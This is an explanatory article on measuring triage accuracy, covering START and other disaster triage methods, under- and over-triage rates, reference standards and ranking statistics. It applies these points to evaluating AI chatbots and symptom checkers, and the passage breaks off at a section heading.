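# Evaluating AI judgment when errors in different directions carry different costs

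## Triage and its two kinds of error

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care when there are too many to treat at once. Armies developed it for their wounded, and ambulance crews later adopted it for train crashes, bombings and earthquakes. Whoever does the sorting can err in two directions, by making a very sick person wait or by rushing someone who could have waited. The two errors harm different people in different ways, which makes it hard to judge a triage method or the person or machine applying it.

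In July 2007 an old steam pipe burst under a Manhattan street and hurt 45 people. One of them, a 51-year-old woman, walked up to an ambulance with chest pain and collapsed in cardiac arrest thirty seconds later. She was the only person who died. Under the usual American rules for such a scene, a patient who can walk is classed as having minor injuries and goes to the back of the queue. Erich (2013) tells her story in *START Over* through the account of John Freese, a physician and former chief medical director of the New York fire department.

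Suppose a second casualty on the same street has a broken ankle, is badly frightened and is breathing 34 times a minute. He cannot walk, and the same rules treat more than 30 breaths a minute as a sign of danger, so a responder sends him to hospital with the first group. But Khorram-Manesh, Nordling and colleagues (2021) point out in their review of triage systems, *A translational triage research development tool*, that fear can speed up breathing without any life-threatening injury. His ankle could have waited for hours, and nobody else can use the ambulance while he is in it.

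### When there is not enough for everyone

A mass-casualty incident produces more casualties at one time than local services can manage by their routine procedures, so no fixed number of victims defines one. *Mass Casualty Triage* (Lerner et al., 2008), a proposed national guideline for the United States, gives the example of thirty victims, who are a different problem with four ambulances than with sixteen. An ambulance crew normally does everything it can for the patient in front of it. In a mass-casualty incident, the crew tries to get the best outcome for the greatest number, which can mean walking past somebody it would have tried to resuscitate on an ordinary day.

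Responders record each decision with a coloured tag so that the people who come after them know whom to move first. The meanings below follow *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, a page on CHEMM, the US health department's website for chemical emergencies.

| Tag | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Immediate | Needs medical attention within minutes, or an hour at most, to survive |
| Yellow | Delayed | Has serious and perhaps life-threatening injuries, but is unlikely to get much worse for several hours |
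| Green | Minor | Has relatively minor injuries and is unlikely to get worse over days |
| Black | Dead or expectant | Is dead, or is unlikely to survive given the injuries, the care available, or both; the living receive pain relief and comfort |

Patients given a black tag have the worst injuries but the lowest priority for an ambulance, so the colours rank patients by priority rather than severity. Unlike the green tag, the black tag also depends on circumstances. A patient who is beyond saving in a field with two paramedics might have survived if the accident had happened outside a large hospital.

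### START, step by step

The most widely used American method for these incidents is START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment. Staff at Hoag Hospital and the Newport Beach Fire Department in California developed it in 1983 for rescuers with basic first-aid skills, according to StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work. A responder needs no equipment and should assess each patient in under a minute. The responder follows the steps in a fixed order and stops at the first one that determines the patient's colour.

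1. **Walking.** The responder calls on everyone who can walk to go to a set place. Those who go are green.
2. **Breathing.** If a remaining patient is not breathing, the responder opens the airway. A patient who still does not breathe is black, and one who starts to breathe is red.
3. **Breathing rate.** A patient who takes more than 30 breaths a minute is red.
4. **Circulation.** The responder feels for a pulse at the wrist, or presses on a fingertip and watches how fast the colour comes back (capillary refill). A patient with no pulse, or whose colour takes more than two seconds to return, is red.
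5. **Commands.** A patient who cannot follow a simple instruction is red. Everyone left over is yellow.

UCSF Fresno's *START Triage Lecture*, a set of teaching slides, applies the steps to a car that swerves to avoid two cyclists and hits a tree. A rear passenger feels a little sick but is on his feet helping the driver, so he is green. The front passenger is unconscious after hitting his head. His breathing rate of 26 a minute is acceptable, but he cannot follow a command, so he is red. One of the cyclists has severe facial injuries and breathes only after a rescuer opens the airway, which also means red. The driver is 65, clear-headed but too shaky to walk, and developed chest pain shortly after the crash. With 28 breaths a minute and normal capillary refill, the driver is yellow. Three more breaths a minute would have made the driver red. The chest pain does not affect the category because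 no step in START includes it.

Each check is a quick stand-in for something a responder has no time to measure. A person who gets up and walks when told must have a working brain and enough blood pressure to stay upright. Fast breathing can come from a chest injury or heavy blood loss. Checking the wrist pulse is a rough substitute for using a blood-pressure cuff, and obeying a command is evidence that the brain is getting oxygen.

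Stand-ins fail, often in a predictable direction. A person having a heart attack may still be able to walk, so the walking test puts some very sick people in the green group. Blood pressure may fall only late in a serious bleed, so a patient with a good pulse can still be in danger. Cold skin slows capillary refill and can get a yellow patient tagged red, and a deaf patient with normal brain function may fail to obey a spoken command. Breathing rate can mislead in either direction. The frightened man with the ankle is an example of one error. In a real case of the other, a woman at the steam-pipe explosion had asthma so severe that she could not exhale any faster. She took 12 breaths a minute, well inside the limit, and responders tagged her yellow.

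### Counting the errors

Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent category than the reference standard assigns, and over-triage means giving a more urgent one. The reference standard is whatever an evaluation treats as the right answer: a rule, the patient's eventual outcome, or the verdict of a panel. Many older texts call it the "gold standard". *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, an article on screening tests, explains that writers have been dropping that phrase because it suggests a certainty the standard often lacks.

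Four colours allow many different mistakes, so to simplify the arithmetic, suppose the only decision is whether to send a patient to emergency care now. Under-triage is then a missed emergency, where a patient who needs emergency care isn't sent. Over-triage is an unnecessary referral, where a patient is sent who doesn't need to go. Here are invented results for a team that sorts 100 casualties.

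| | Emergency, by the reference standard | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team sends to emergency care | 16 | 12 (unnecessary referrals) | 28 |
| Team tells to wait | 4 (missed emergencies) | 68 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Four rates describe this table.

- **Prevalence** is the share of true emergencies among the cases judged: 20 out of 100, or 20%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of true emergencies that the team catches: 16 out of 20, or 80%.
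- **Specificity** is the share of non-emergencies that the team correctly tells to wait: 68 out of 80, or 85%.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of non-emergencies that the team wrongly sends: 12 out of 80, or 15%. It always equals one minus specificity.

Sensitivity is calculated only from the left-hand column and the false-alarm rate only from the middle one, so neither figure alone describes the team's performance. For example, a responder who sends everyone to hospital has perfect sensitivity without distinguishing patients who need hospital care from those who don't.

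The most obvious single score is accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right. This team made 16 + 68 = 84 correct decisions out of 100, so its accuracy is 84%. Suppose a second team, more reluctant to send patients, sorts the same casualties. It sends only 10 of the 20 true emergencies, along with 6 of the other 80 patients, so it makes 10 + 74 = 84 correct decisions. Both teams made 16 mistakes, but the first team's left four people in danger and the second's left ten. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the teams because it counts a missed emergency and an unnecessary referral as equally bad.

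It has a further weakness, which is easier to see in the formula:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

How much sensitivity affects accuracy depends on how common emergencies are. If both teams kept the same sensitivity and specificity at a scene where only 5% of casualties were true emergencies, the first team's accuracy would be 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.85, or about 85%. The second team, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 92.5%, would score about 90%. It would be more accurate despite missing half of all emergencies, and a responder who told every patient to wait would be more accurate than either team, at 95%.

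### What disaster medicine had to work out

None of this can be calculated until someone has decided which patients were true emergencies. That can be hard, as the woman at the steam-pipe explosion shows. Freese's complaint was that START had sorted patients like her exactly as its rules required. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* (Carenzo, Gamberini and colleagues, 2024) defines accurate triage as agreement with the algorithm, and by that definition her green tag was correct. Judged by what happened half a minute later, it was badly wrong. *Mass Casualty Triage* reported in 2008 that the field had no measure for judging whether a triage decision was right. The natural remedy is a panel of experts, but experts disagree about the same patients.

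A missed emergency can kill the patient. Over-triage can mean an unnecessary trip to hospital, but it can also kill when it uses up care that somebody else needed more. How likely that is depends on the scene. German emergency services use a method called PRIOR that over-triages on purpose. In *A novel laypeople mass-casualty assessment algorithm*, Del Tedesco, Sieg and colleagues (2026) judge that deliberate over-triage may be manageable where emergency services are well developed and risky where staff are few.

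New York's fire department made a similar choice after seeing what START could miss. It added an orange tag, between yellow and red, and required it for patients with continuing chest pain or trouble breathing. Some of those patients will turn out to have nothing seriously wrong but will still have moved ahead of others in the queue. The department accepted that in order to catch the rest. Ample resources can also keep a wrong tag from harming a patient. The department had plenty of ambulances, and Erich reports that it had seen no bad outcomes from delayed care among patients whom START sorted badly.

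It is also hard to know how far to trust a measured rate. Mass-casualty incidents are rare, and responders have little time to keep good records during them, so researchers rely heavily on drills, written cases and ordinary accident victims. Responders may do better in a drill than in a real incident. Samples are also often small. The invented table above includes only 20 true emergencies, so each one accounts for five percentage points of sensitivity, and catching or missing one more would have moved the result from 80% to 85% or 75%. Patients' conditions also change, so a tag that was right at noon may be wrong by 12:30, and an evaluator who examines the patient later can mistake deterioration for a triage error.

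Anyone who tests an AI system's judgment has to decide what the right answer is, how much worse one error is than the other, and how far to trust the measured rate. Suppose a researcher gives a chatbot a vignette, a short written patient case, and asks whether the patient should go to an emergency department or wait. Somebody has to decide which advice is right and how many needless hospital trips are as bad as one missed heart attack. If nobody sets that number, a plain accuracy score counts the two errors equally. The researcher also has to judge how well results from a limited set of written cases apply to real patients. The statistics are the same for AI as for other medical tests. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics*, a 2026 German article on AI that reads heart tracings, defines sensitivity, specificity and prevalence the way doctors do for any other test.

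## Counting errors in each direction

On 23 April 2002, a commuter train carrying 262 people collided head-on with a freight train in Placentia, California. Paramedics used START triage to sort the passengers. Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009), in *Does START triage work?*, later reviewed the hospital records of 148 of them to see how badly hurt each one had been. Nobody had done this before for all the patients of a real disaster.

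A patient counted as truly red if they needed one of a short list of urgent treatments within six hours, truly yellow if they did not but stayed in hospital for at least a day, and truly green otherwise.

| | Truly red | Truly yellow | Truly green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged red | 2 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Tagged yellow | 0 | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| Tagged green | 0 | 3 | 55 | 58 |
| Total | 2 | 26 | 120 | 148 |

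The paramedics chose the right colour for 2 + 9 + 55 = 66 patients, an accuracy of 44.6%. They over-triaged 14 + 6 + 59 = 79 patients and under-triaged three, a ratio of about 26 to 1.

Of the three under-triaged patients, one had a chipped vertebra, one had a spinal cord injury but could still walk, and one had a concussion and a broken rib. All three stayed in hospital for more than a day, but none needed intensive treatment. Of the six people with minor injuries who got red tags, three may have blacked out briefly or could not remember the crash. Another was anxious and taking 30 breaths a minute, just within START's limit.

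Some of these errors came from the paramedics rather than from START. Seven of the over-triaged patients were walking at the scene, according to their records, and START would have tagged them green at the first step. Another common error involved patients strapped to backboards, whom paramedics seem to have treated as unable to walk. Of these patients, 22 turned out to have minor injuries. Kahn and colleagues could not determine how many of the remaining errors came from START and how many from the people using it.

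A responder who tagged everyone green without looking would have been right about 120 of 148 patients, or 81%, nearly twice the paramedics' accuracy. That responder would have missed all 28 seriously hurt patients, including the two who should have been tagged red, both of whom died.

A table with three categories can be reduced to a two-way table in several ways. If red and yellow both count as emergencies, the paramedics caught 25 of 28, a sensitivity of 89.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 65 out of 120, or 54.2%. If only red counts, they caught both true emergencies (far too few to establish a rate), with a false-alarm rate of 20 out of 146, or 13.7%. A reader cannot work out one pair of figures from the other.

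### Putting patients in the right order

Accuracy doesn't measure whether patients are ranked in the right order, which matters when ambulances are leaving one at a time. Paramedics might give most people too urgent a tag and still send the sickest first. At Placentia they did send the red-tagged patients early. Half of these had reached hospital within 1.29 hours of the crash, compared with 2.35 hours for yellow and 2.33 for green. Nearly all the green patients travelled together in two buses, which may be why they arrived no later than the yellow ones.

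Kahn and colleagues measured the ordering with the Obuchowski statistic. To calculate it, take every possible pair of patients whose true categories differ and check which of the two had the more urgent tag. Placentia has 3,412 such pairs. The sicker patient had the more urgent tag in 2,343 of them (69%) and the less urgent tag in 249 (7%). In the other 820 pairs (24%) both patients had the same colour. A correctly ordered pair scores one point and a tie scores half a point:

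(2,343 + 820 ÷ 2) ÷ 3,412 = 0.81

Kahn and colleagues describe this as an 81% chance that the sicker of two patients got the higher tag. The chance was actually 69%, and the other 12 percentage points come from counting each tie as half. Random tagging scores 0.5 on average and perfect tagging scores 1. When there are only two true categories, the same calculation gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen emergency ranks above a randomly chosen non-emergency.

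Tagging everyone green scores 0.5, because every pair is then a tie. In that respect the statistic is a better guide than accuracy. But it measures only how patients are ordered, so it barely reflects whether they are tagged too high or too low. A hospital that knew only the 0.81 would not know that 20 of the 22 red-tagged patients on their way had been tagged wrongly.

### The same errors as different rates

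Turning three under-triaged patients into a percentage means choosing what to divide by. The Placentia table allows at least three choices.

| Divide by | Under-triage rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| All 148 patients | 2.0% | How common the error was at this scene |
| The 58 patients tagged green | 5.2% | How likely a green-tagged patient was to be seriously hurt |
| The 28 patients truly red or yellow | 10.7% | How likely a seriously hurt patient was to get a green tag |

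All three rates are correct. The second helps a doctor looking after patients tagged green judge how many may need more urgent care. The third is one minus the sensitivity, and it is the best of the three for comparing triage methods because adding patients with minor injuries does not lower it. Over-triage rates also depend on the denominator. The 79 over-triaged patients were 53% of all patients but 88% of the 90 tagged red or yellow.

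Specificity depends on the denominator too. Kahn and colleagues followed the order of START's steps, so they calculated the figures for red among only the 90 patients without a green tag. Of those, 88 were not truly red, and paramedics tagged 68 of the 88 yellow, for a specificity of 77.3%. Among all 148 patients, 146 were not truly red and 126 of those got another colour, for a specificity of 86.3%. Both figures reflect the same 20 mistaken red tags. The gap is wider for yellow, where specificity is 11.9% by the stepwise method and 51.6% among all patients.

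Hospitals have long disagreed about how to count these errors. When an injured person arrives, staff decide whether to call a full trauma team, a smaller one or none. Under-triage means not calling the full team for somebody with severe injuries. Lapidus, Bäckström and colleagues (2024) examined four years of these decisions in *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients*, using data from Södersjukhuset, a large Stockholm hospital that is not a trauma centre. The hospital received 849 patients who scored above 15 on a standard scale of injury severity, and staff called the full team for 19 of them. Under Swedish guidelines, the under-triage rate is the other 830 divided by all 849, or 98%.

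The American College of Surgeons divides by everyone for whom staff did not call the full team, severely injured or not. In the Stockholm data that is 3,427 people, and the under-triage rate drops to 24%. It would drop further with complete records, because the Swedish registry leaves out people with lesser injuries for whom nobody called a team. The College recommends keeping under-triage to 5% or less. Södersjukhuset would meet that limit if the records included about 13,200 more people with minor injuries, even though it would have missed the same 830 patients.

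The hospital's mix of patients also matters when interpreting the 98%. Stockholm's ambulances are supposed to take people with obviously severe injuries to the regional trauma centre, so Södersjukhuset mostly gets the less obvious cases. The median age of its severely injured patients was 71, and more than half had been hurt in a low fall. Lapidus and colleagues doubt that a score above 15 is a good test of who needed the full team.

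The two methods can even lead to opposite conclusions about whether triage is getting better or worse. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation* (Linder, Holmberg and colleagues, 2019) followed five Swedish hospitals as they adopted new criteria for calling trauma teams.

| | Old criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by the severely injured | 50 of 93 (53.8%) | 39 of 79 (49.4%) |
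| Divided by everyone without a full team | 50 of 1,037 (4.8%) | 39 of 551 (7.1%) |

Staff called the smaller team about half as often under the new criteria, and nearly all the patients who no longer got a team had no severe injury. This shrank the denominator of the American rate, so that rate rose past the 5% limit, while the Swedish rate fell. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance.

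*Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* calls the Swedish method "highly debatable", arguing that severely injured patients who get only a consultation differ considerably from those for whom staff call a team. If that is right, some of the patients counted as missed never needed a team. But this is an objection to the reference standard, and it applies equally to the American rate, since both methods count the same missed patients.

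Some researchers mix the two approaches. *Calculating trauma triage precision* divides the number of under-triaged patients by the number with major injuries, and the number of over-triaged patients by the number who got a trauma team. This is fine as long as readers know about it, but they need the underlying counts to convert either rate to match another study.

### One step wrong or two

Counting the errors in each direction doesn't show how large each error was. Of the 79 over-triage errors at Placentia, 73 were wrong by one category and six by two. A man with bruises who is tagged yellow still waits behind everyone tagged red, but if he is tagged red, he competes for the first ambulance. Under-triage errors also differ in size. In Stockholm, staff called the smaller team for 348 of the 830 under-triaged patients and no team for the other 482, and the 98% rate doesn't distinguish between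 the two groups.

One remedy is to give bigger errors a bigger penalty. Kahn and colleagues calculated the Obuchowski statistic without doing this, so confusing red with green counted no more than confusing red with yellow. *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical utility of a new noninvasive index*, a study of tests for fatty liver, used the same statistic with a penalty of 0.5 for confusing neighbouring stages of the disease, 0.75 for stages two apart and 1 for stages three apart. Any such penalties are judgements about harm, and another researcher could reasonably choose different ones. Reporting one-step and two-step errors separately lets readers apply their own penalties.

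*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared nurses with two chatbots, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3, on 1,505 children who came to a Turkish emergency department. Paediatric specialists set the reference standard on a five-level scale. The nurses were only modestly more accurate than Grok 3, at 53.1% against 47.0%, but Grok 3 was wrong by two or more levels for 75 children and the nurses for 27. ChatGPT 4o, which was 76.1% accurate, made 11 errors of that size. Newer models have since replaced both chatbots.

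### Other tests of disaster triage

Placentia was one crash with mostly minor injuries. *METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 32 studies of START, most of which used drills, written cases or computer simulations. It estimated that responders chose the right category for 73% of patients, over-triaged 14% and under-triaged 10%. The figures don't add up to 100% because 24 studies supplied usable counts of correct decisions, but only 18 reported the direction of the errors. Responders were least accurate with yellow patients, placing 66% correctly, compared with 80% of red, 85% of black and 87% of green patients.

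The results behind these averages varied very widely. Accuracy ranged from 27% in one study to 99% in another, and over-triage ranged from under 1% to 53%, the Placentia figure. The averages also depend on how they are calculated. Average under-triage is 10% if the method allows the true rate to differ between studies, and 6% if it assumes a single true rate. Franc and colleagues concluded that START is not accurate enough to rely on.

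The direction of the errors can also reverse. The systematic review *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* includes a 2015 American study in which START put 55 patients in the right category, over-triaged 12 and under-triaged 33. More than a third of those patients were truly red or black, compared with two of the 148 at Placentia. Nobody can under-triage a patient who belongs in the lowest category, or over-triage one who belongs in the highest. There is therefore more room for over-triage when most injuries are minor, and more room for under-triage when many patients are dying. This is a strong reason not to compare error rates over all patients between scenes.

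The most recent of these tests concerns Ten Second Triage, a British method that requires no measurements, not even a pulse. NHS England developed it so that police officers and firefighters could sort casualties before ambulance crews arrived. In *The Ten Second Triage Tool*, Park, Vassallo and colleagues (2026) tested it at a training ground on 37 simulated casualties, most of them actors, in seven runs with different teams. They compared it with the existing NHS method, the Major Incident Triage Tool, which uses measurements such as breathing rate. Ten Second Triage took about 10 seconds per casualty, and the older tool took about 31.

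| | Correct | Over-triaged | Under-triaged | Overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START at Placentia (Kahn and colleagues) | 44.6% | 53.4% | 2.0% | – |
| START, combined studies (Franc and colleagues) | 73% | 14% | 10% | – |
| Ten Second Triage, 259 decisions (Park and colleagues) | 80.3% | 13.1% | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| Major Incident Triage Tool, 111 decisions (Park and colleagues) | 79.3% | 12.6% | 5.4% | 2.7% |

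The casualties and reference standards were different for Ten Second Triage and START, so this table does not show that Ten Second Triage is more accurate. The last two rows are easier to compare because both methods were used on the same casualties. The newer method was about as accurate and much faster.

The numbers in the last column are small, but they change the comparison. Responders failed to tag or count one casualty with Ten Second Triage and three with the older tool. Park and colleagues list these people separately from the under-triaged, but a badly hurt person whom nobody has found is at least as poorly off as one with the wrong tag. Counting them as under-triaged gives rates of 6.6% for Ten Second Triage and 8.1% for the older tool, which makes Ten Second Triage slightly better on this measure instead of slightly worse.

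Park and colleagues report totals for each run but no category-by-category table. The totals show that responders using Ten Second Triage under-triaged 16 casualties, but not whether those people were tagged one step too low or had life-threatening injuries and were tagged as walking wounded.

### Publish the whole table

Tests of AI advice have often reported even less. Symptom checkers are websites and apps that suggest what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, a 2026 reporting guideline, the first systematic test, in 2015, measured the proportion of cases each app got right, and most later studies have used the same procedure. That score doesn't show the direction of the errors. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* compared full tables from 2015 and 2020 and found that the apps made nearly three over-triage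 errors for every under-triage error in 2015, but about equal numbers of each in 2020. The 2020 apps sent fewer people to emergency care needlessly but mistook more emergencies for something less urgent.

Anyone who tests an AI system's triage should publish the full table of results, with a row for each recommendation the system can give, a column for each correct category, and a raw count in every cell. Cases where the system gave no clear recommendation need their own row. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 test on questions about breathing problems, found that Grok 4.1 gave no explicit recommendation in 6 of its 150 answers.

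Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) published a table of this kind in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*. They tested an AI health assistant made by Verily on invented patients, with a panel of physicians as the reference standard. These are the results for the 770 cases the panel could classify.

| Assistant's advice | Truly urgent | Truly non-urgent | Truly self-care |
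|---|---|---|---|
| Seek immediate care | 378 | 17 | 0 |
| Seek non-urgent care | 27 | 232 | 23 |
| Look after yourself at home | 1 | 56 | 36 |
| Total | 406 | 305 | 59 |

Patwardhan and colleagues set a separate limit for each kind of error before the test. The assistant under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%, against a limit of 5%) and 56 of 305 non-urgent cases (18.4%, against a limit of 15%), exceeding both limits. It over-triaged 40 of the 364 cases that were not urgent (11.0%), well below the limit of 30%.

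The table also shows that only one of the 28 under-triaged urgent cases was wrong by two steps. The 11.0% over-triage rate is an average of 5.6% for non-urgent cases and 39.0% for self-care cases, and it is low mainly because the test included few self-care cases. If half of the people without an urgent problem needed only self-care, the same assistant would over-triage about 22% of them.

Readers can also use a full table to check a paper's arithmetic. In their summary, Aygun and colleagues report that the nurses over-triaged 187 children and under-triaged 519, but the cells of their table add up to 295 and 411. Both pairs total 706 errors, so the nurses' accuracy is 53.1% either way, and a reader who had only the accuracy could not have found the discrepancy.

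## What counts as the right triage category

At Placentia, Kahn and colleagues decided which passengers were true emergencies by looking up the treatment each had needed. Other researchers have used injury scores, deaths, the triage method's own rules, or definitions agreed by a group of experts. The same patient often falls into different categories under different standards, so the choice of standard can change a method's error rate and even its rank against other methods.

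### Scoring the injuries

The usual standard in trauma research is the Injury Severity Score. Doctors grade each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage* (Tiyawat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation, which takes the worst grade in each of six body regions and adds the squares of the three highest. A patient with a grade 4 head injury, a grade 3 broken thigh and grade 1 cuts scores 16 + 9 + 1 = 26. Researchers usually count a score above 15 as severe. Some papers write "15 or above" or "16+", but these select the same patients because no three squares add up to 15.

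*The Injury Severity Score Development and Potential Usefulness* introduced the score and tested it against survival. It found that injuries that were not life-threatening alone could markedly raise mortality in combination, which is a good reason to add several grades together. But the score measures how severe the injuries are, and triage also depends on how soon the patient needs treatment. A single grade 3 wound that is bleeding fast scores only 9, while two grade 3 fractures in different regions score 18 even if both can wait until evening. Two grade 4 head injuries score 16, the same as one, because each region counts only once.

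The score also covers only injuries. The woman who collapsed after the steam-pipe explosion would have got points for any burns or wounds, but none for her cardiac arrest.

### Looking at treatment and survival

Baxt and Upenieks proposed criteria based on the treatment a patient needed. Garner and colleagues adapted this approach to disasters in *Comparative analysis of multiple-casualty incident triage algorithms* (2001), which tested triage methods on the records of 1,144 adults at two trauma centres. Under Garner's criteria, a patient was a true emergency if they had a non-orthopaedic operation within six hours or received certain other urgent treatments, such as more than a litre of fluid to keep their blood pressure up or a pressure monitor inside the skull.

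Lists like this go out of date as medical practice changes. *Paediatric major incident triage* (Malik, Chernbumroong and colleagues, 2021) points out that hospitals now tend to give blood instead of large volumes of fluid. Later research also found that skull monitoring did not correlate with how well the brain recovered. A patient who met Garner's criteria in 2001 might therefore not meet them with the same injuries today.

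Treatment criteria can at least be applied to real disasters. Researchers used Baxt's criteria to reassess 208 victims of the July 2005 London bombings, according to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* (Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues, 2022). START and two other triage methods each gave top priority to half of the critically injured and to none of the other victims.

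Death is easier to record and harder to dispute than treatment, but it identifies very few emergencies. Malik and colleagues studied 4,962 injured children in a trauma registry for England and Wales, of whom 53 died. Another 1,324 survived after urgent, life-saving treatment, and a standard based on death would count them as non-emergencies. The registry also omits anyone who died before reaching hospital.

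### Following the method's own rules

In a drill, the simplest approach is to compare each decision with the tag that the triage method requires. The organisers write a breathing rate and a pulse on a card, and the method gives the right tag from those, without any hospital records. This is a sensible way to test whether responders have learned the method, but it cannot show when the method itself is wrong, as it was for the woman at the steam-pipe explosion.

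An Italian trial in Wisnesky and colleagues' review asked 400 non-professional first responders to triage patients described on paper. Those who had just had a short lesson in the START triage method sorted 94.2% of patients correctly, compared with 59.8% for the rest, and had 91 "preventable deaths" compared with 458. The review lists the trial's reference standard, which determined the correct answers, as unreported. If those answers came from START, the lesson had taught one group the rules used to mark the test, and the death counts depended on the same rules. The trial would then be good evidence that people can learn START quickly, but no evidence that START puts the right patients first.

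### Definitions agreed by experts

In *A Consensus-based Gold Standard for the Evaluation of Mass Casualty Triage Systems*, Lerner, McKee and colleagues (2014) set out to define every category in terms researchers could apply to any triage method. They recruited 13 experts through their own contacts and those contacts' referrals. They asked six of the experts what should define each category, without letting them see one another's answers, and stopped interviewing when they heard no new themes.

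The interviews produced a list of possible criteria, which went to all the experts in a modified Delphi survey. In a Delphi survey, people vote separately over several rounds, and the organisers revise the proposals in between. Twelve experts voted in each of the first two rounds, when they could also add, remove or change criteria, and all 13 voted in the third. A criterion needed at least 80% agreement, or 11 of the 13 votes in the third round. All but one passed 90% in that round. Lerner and colleagues edited the remaining criterion, and the experts approved it in a single vote by e-mail.

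Malik and colleagues applied the resulting definitions to the children in the registry. A child belonged in the top category, equivalent to a red tag, if at least one of these applied:

| When | Treatment or finding |
|---|---|
| On arrival at hospital | Uncontrolled bleeding |
| Within 2 hours of arrival | A chest tube; drugs into a vein to raise blood pressure; cuts through burnt skin to relieve pressure |
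| Within 4 hours of arrival | A breathing tube or similar airway treatment, including one given before arrival; surgery on the brain or blood vessels, or to stop bleeding, in the head, neck or torso; surgery to save a limb with no pulse; resuscitation after a cardiac arrest, including one on the way to hospital |

Most of these criteria are treatments, so the definitions share some weaknesses with Garner's. But they cover every category, from minor injuries to the dead, and 13 experts, rather than one research team, had to accept them. Still, the voting shows only that these experts agreed with one another. A panel recruited through other contacts might have chosen a different time limit for a chest tube.

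### The same patients under different standards

*Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation* (Düsing, Hagebusch and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,754 injured adults whom ambulance crews brought to 12 major trauma centres in Germany and Switzerland. The crews had to decide whether each patient needed a trauma team, and Düsing and colleagues judged these decisions by two standards. The narrower standard was an injury score of 16 or more, while the wider one required any of 20 criteria, including emergency surgery, more than a day in intensive care, and abnormal vital signs. They also worked out what would have happened if the crews had strictly followed national guidelines.

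| | Injury score of 16 or more | Any of 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who needed a team | 261 | 764 |
| Under-triage, actual decisions | 40 (15.3%) | 274 (35.9%) |
| Under-triage, guidelines followed strictly | 60 (23.0%) | 327 (42.8%) |
| Team called but not needed, out of 974 actual calls | 753 (77.3%) | 484 (49.7%) |

The need for a team was about three times as common under the wider standard, and the under-triage rate in practice more than doubled. Meanwhile, the share of unnecessary calls fell from 77% to 50%. The American College of Surgeons recommends a limit of 50%, so the crews just met it by one standard and greatly exceeded it by the other, with exactly the same decisions. (The paper's summary gives 26.2% where the table above has 23.0%. The larger figure is actually the share of all patients for whom the guidelines recommended a team.)

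The wider standard probably counts some people who did not need a team. Half of the 274 patients whom crews under-triaged by this standard had injury scores of 4 or less, and 4 is the score for a single moderate injury. Taking more than 29 breaths a minute meets one of the criteria, so the frightened man with the broken ankle, who was taking 34, would count as a true emergency. Düsing and colleagues suggest that requiring two criteria might be better. But 76 of the 274 went to intensive care, and the injury score would have excluded many of them.

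Changing the standard can also reverse a comparison between two triage methods. Tiyawat and colleagues tested SALT, which *Mass Casualty Triage* had proposed for the United States, and META, a Spanish method, on the records of 3,097 patients at a trauma centre in Milwaukee. When the standard was the Revised Trauma Score, which combines breathing rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness, SALT caught 94.9% of the patients who belonged in the top category and META caught 91.5%. When the standard was the expert definitions, SALT caught 68.6% and META caught 77.1%.

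A likely reason is that META has a step for finding patients who need early surgery. The expert definitions count surgery, whereas the Revised Trauma Score uses only vital signs. The two standards differed even more on the less urgent patients. The Revised Trauma Score put 82.0% of the 3,097 patients in the minor category, and the expert definitions put 0.7% there. Lerner had also led the work on SALT, but SALT did not have the higher sensitivity under the expert definitions. It had the lower false-alarm rate under both standards.

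Malik and colleagues' children make it possible to check the injury score directly against the expert definitions.

| | Top category by the expert definitions | Other categories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury score above 15 | 849 | 768 | 1,617 |
| Injury score of 15 or below | 494 | 2,851 | 3,345 |
| Total | 1,343 | 3,619 | 4,962 |

A triage tool that picked out every child with a score above 15 and nobody else would be perfect by the first standard. By the second, it would have a sensitivity of 63% (849 of 1,343) and a false-alarm rate of 21% (768 of 3,619). The British army's triage tool caught 73.6% of the children with scores above 15, 75.7% of those in the top category and 94.3% of those who died.

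Malik and colleagues compared the available standards and recommended the expert definitions. They rejected the injury score because it was a poor guide to who needed treatment, and Garner's criteria because parts were out of date. The expert criteria Wallis published in 2006 applied only to children and had time limits better suited to a battlefield, such as one hour for opening the chest or abdomen.

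The study's evidence for the expert definitions includes the rate of admission to intensive care, which was 60.2% for children in the top category and 8.5% for those in the next one down. Some of that difference is built into the definitions, since a child with a breathing tube will usually go to intensive care. The two groups' median injury scores, 17 and 9, are more independent of the definitions. The study excluded 10,171 of the 15,133 children in the registry because their records lacked vital signs from before they reached hospital. Of those excluded, 3.1% died, compared with 1.1% of those included.

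A researcher can use more than one standard. Wallis and Carley (2006) compared four triage tools on 3,461 injured South African children and scored each tool against two versions of the injury score and a modified form of Garner's criteria.

### Need, care and scarcity

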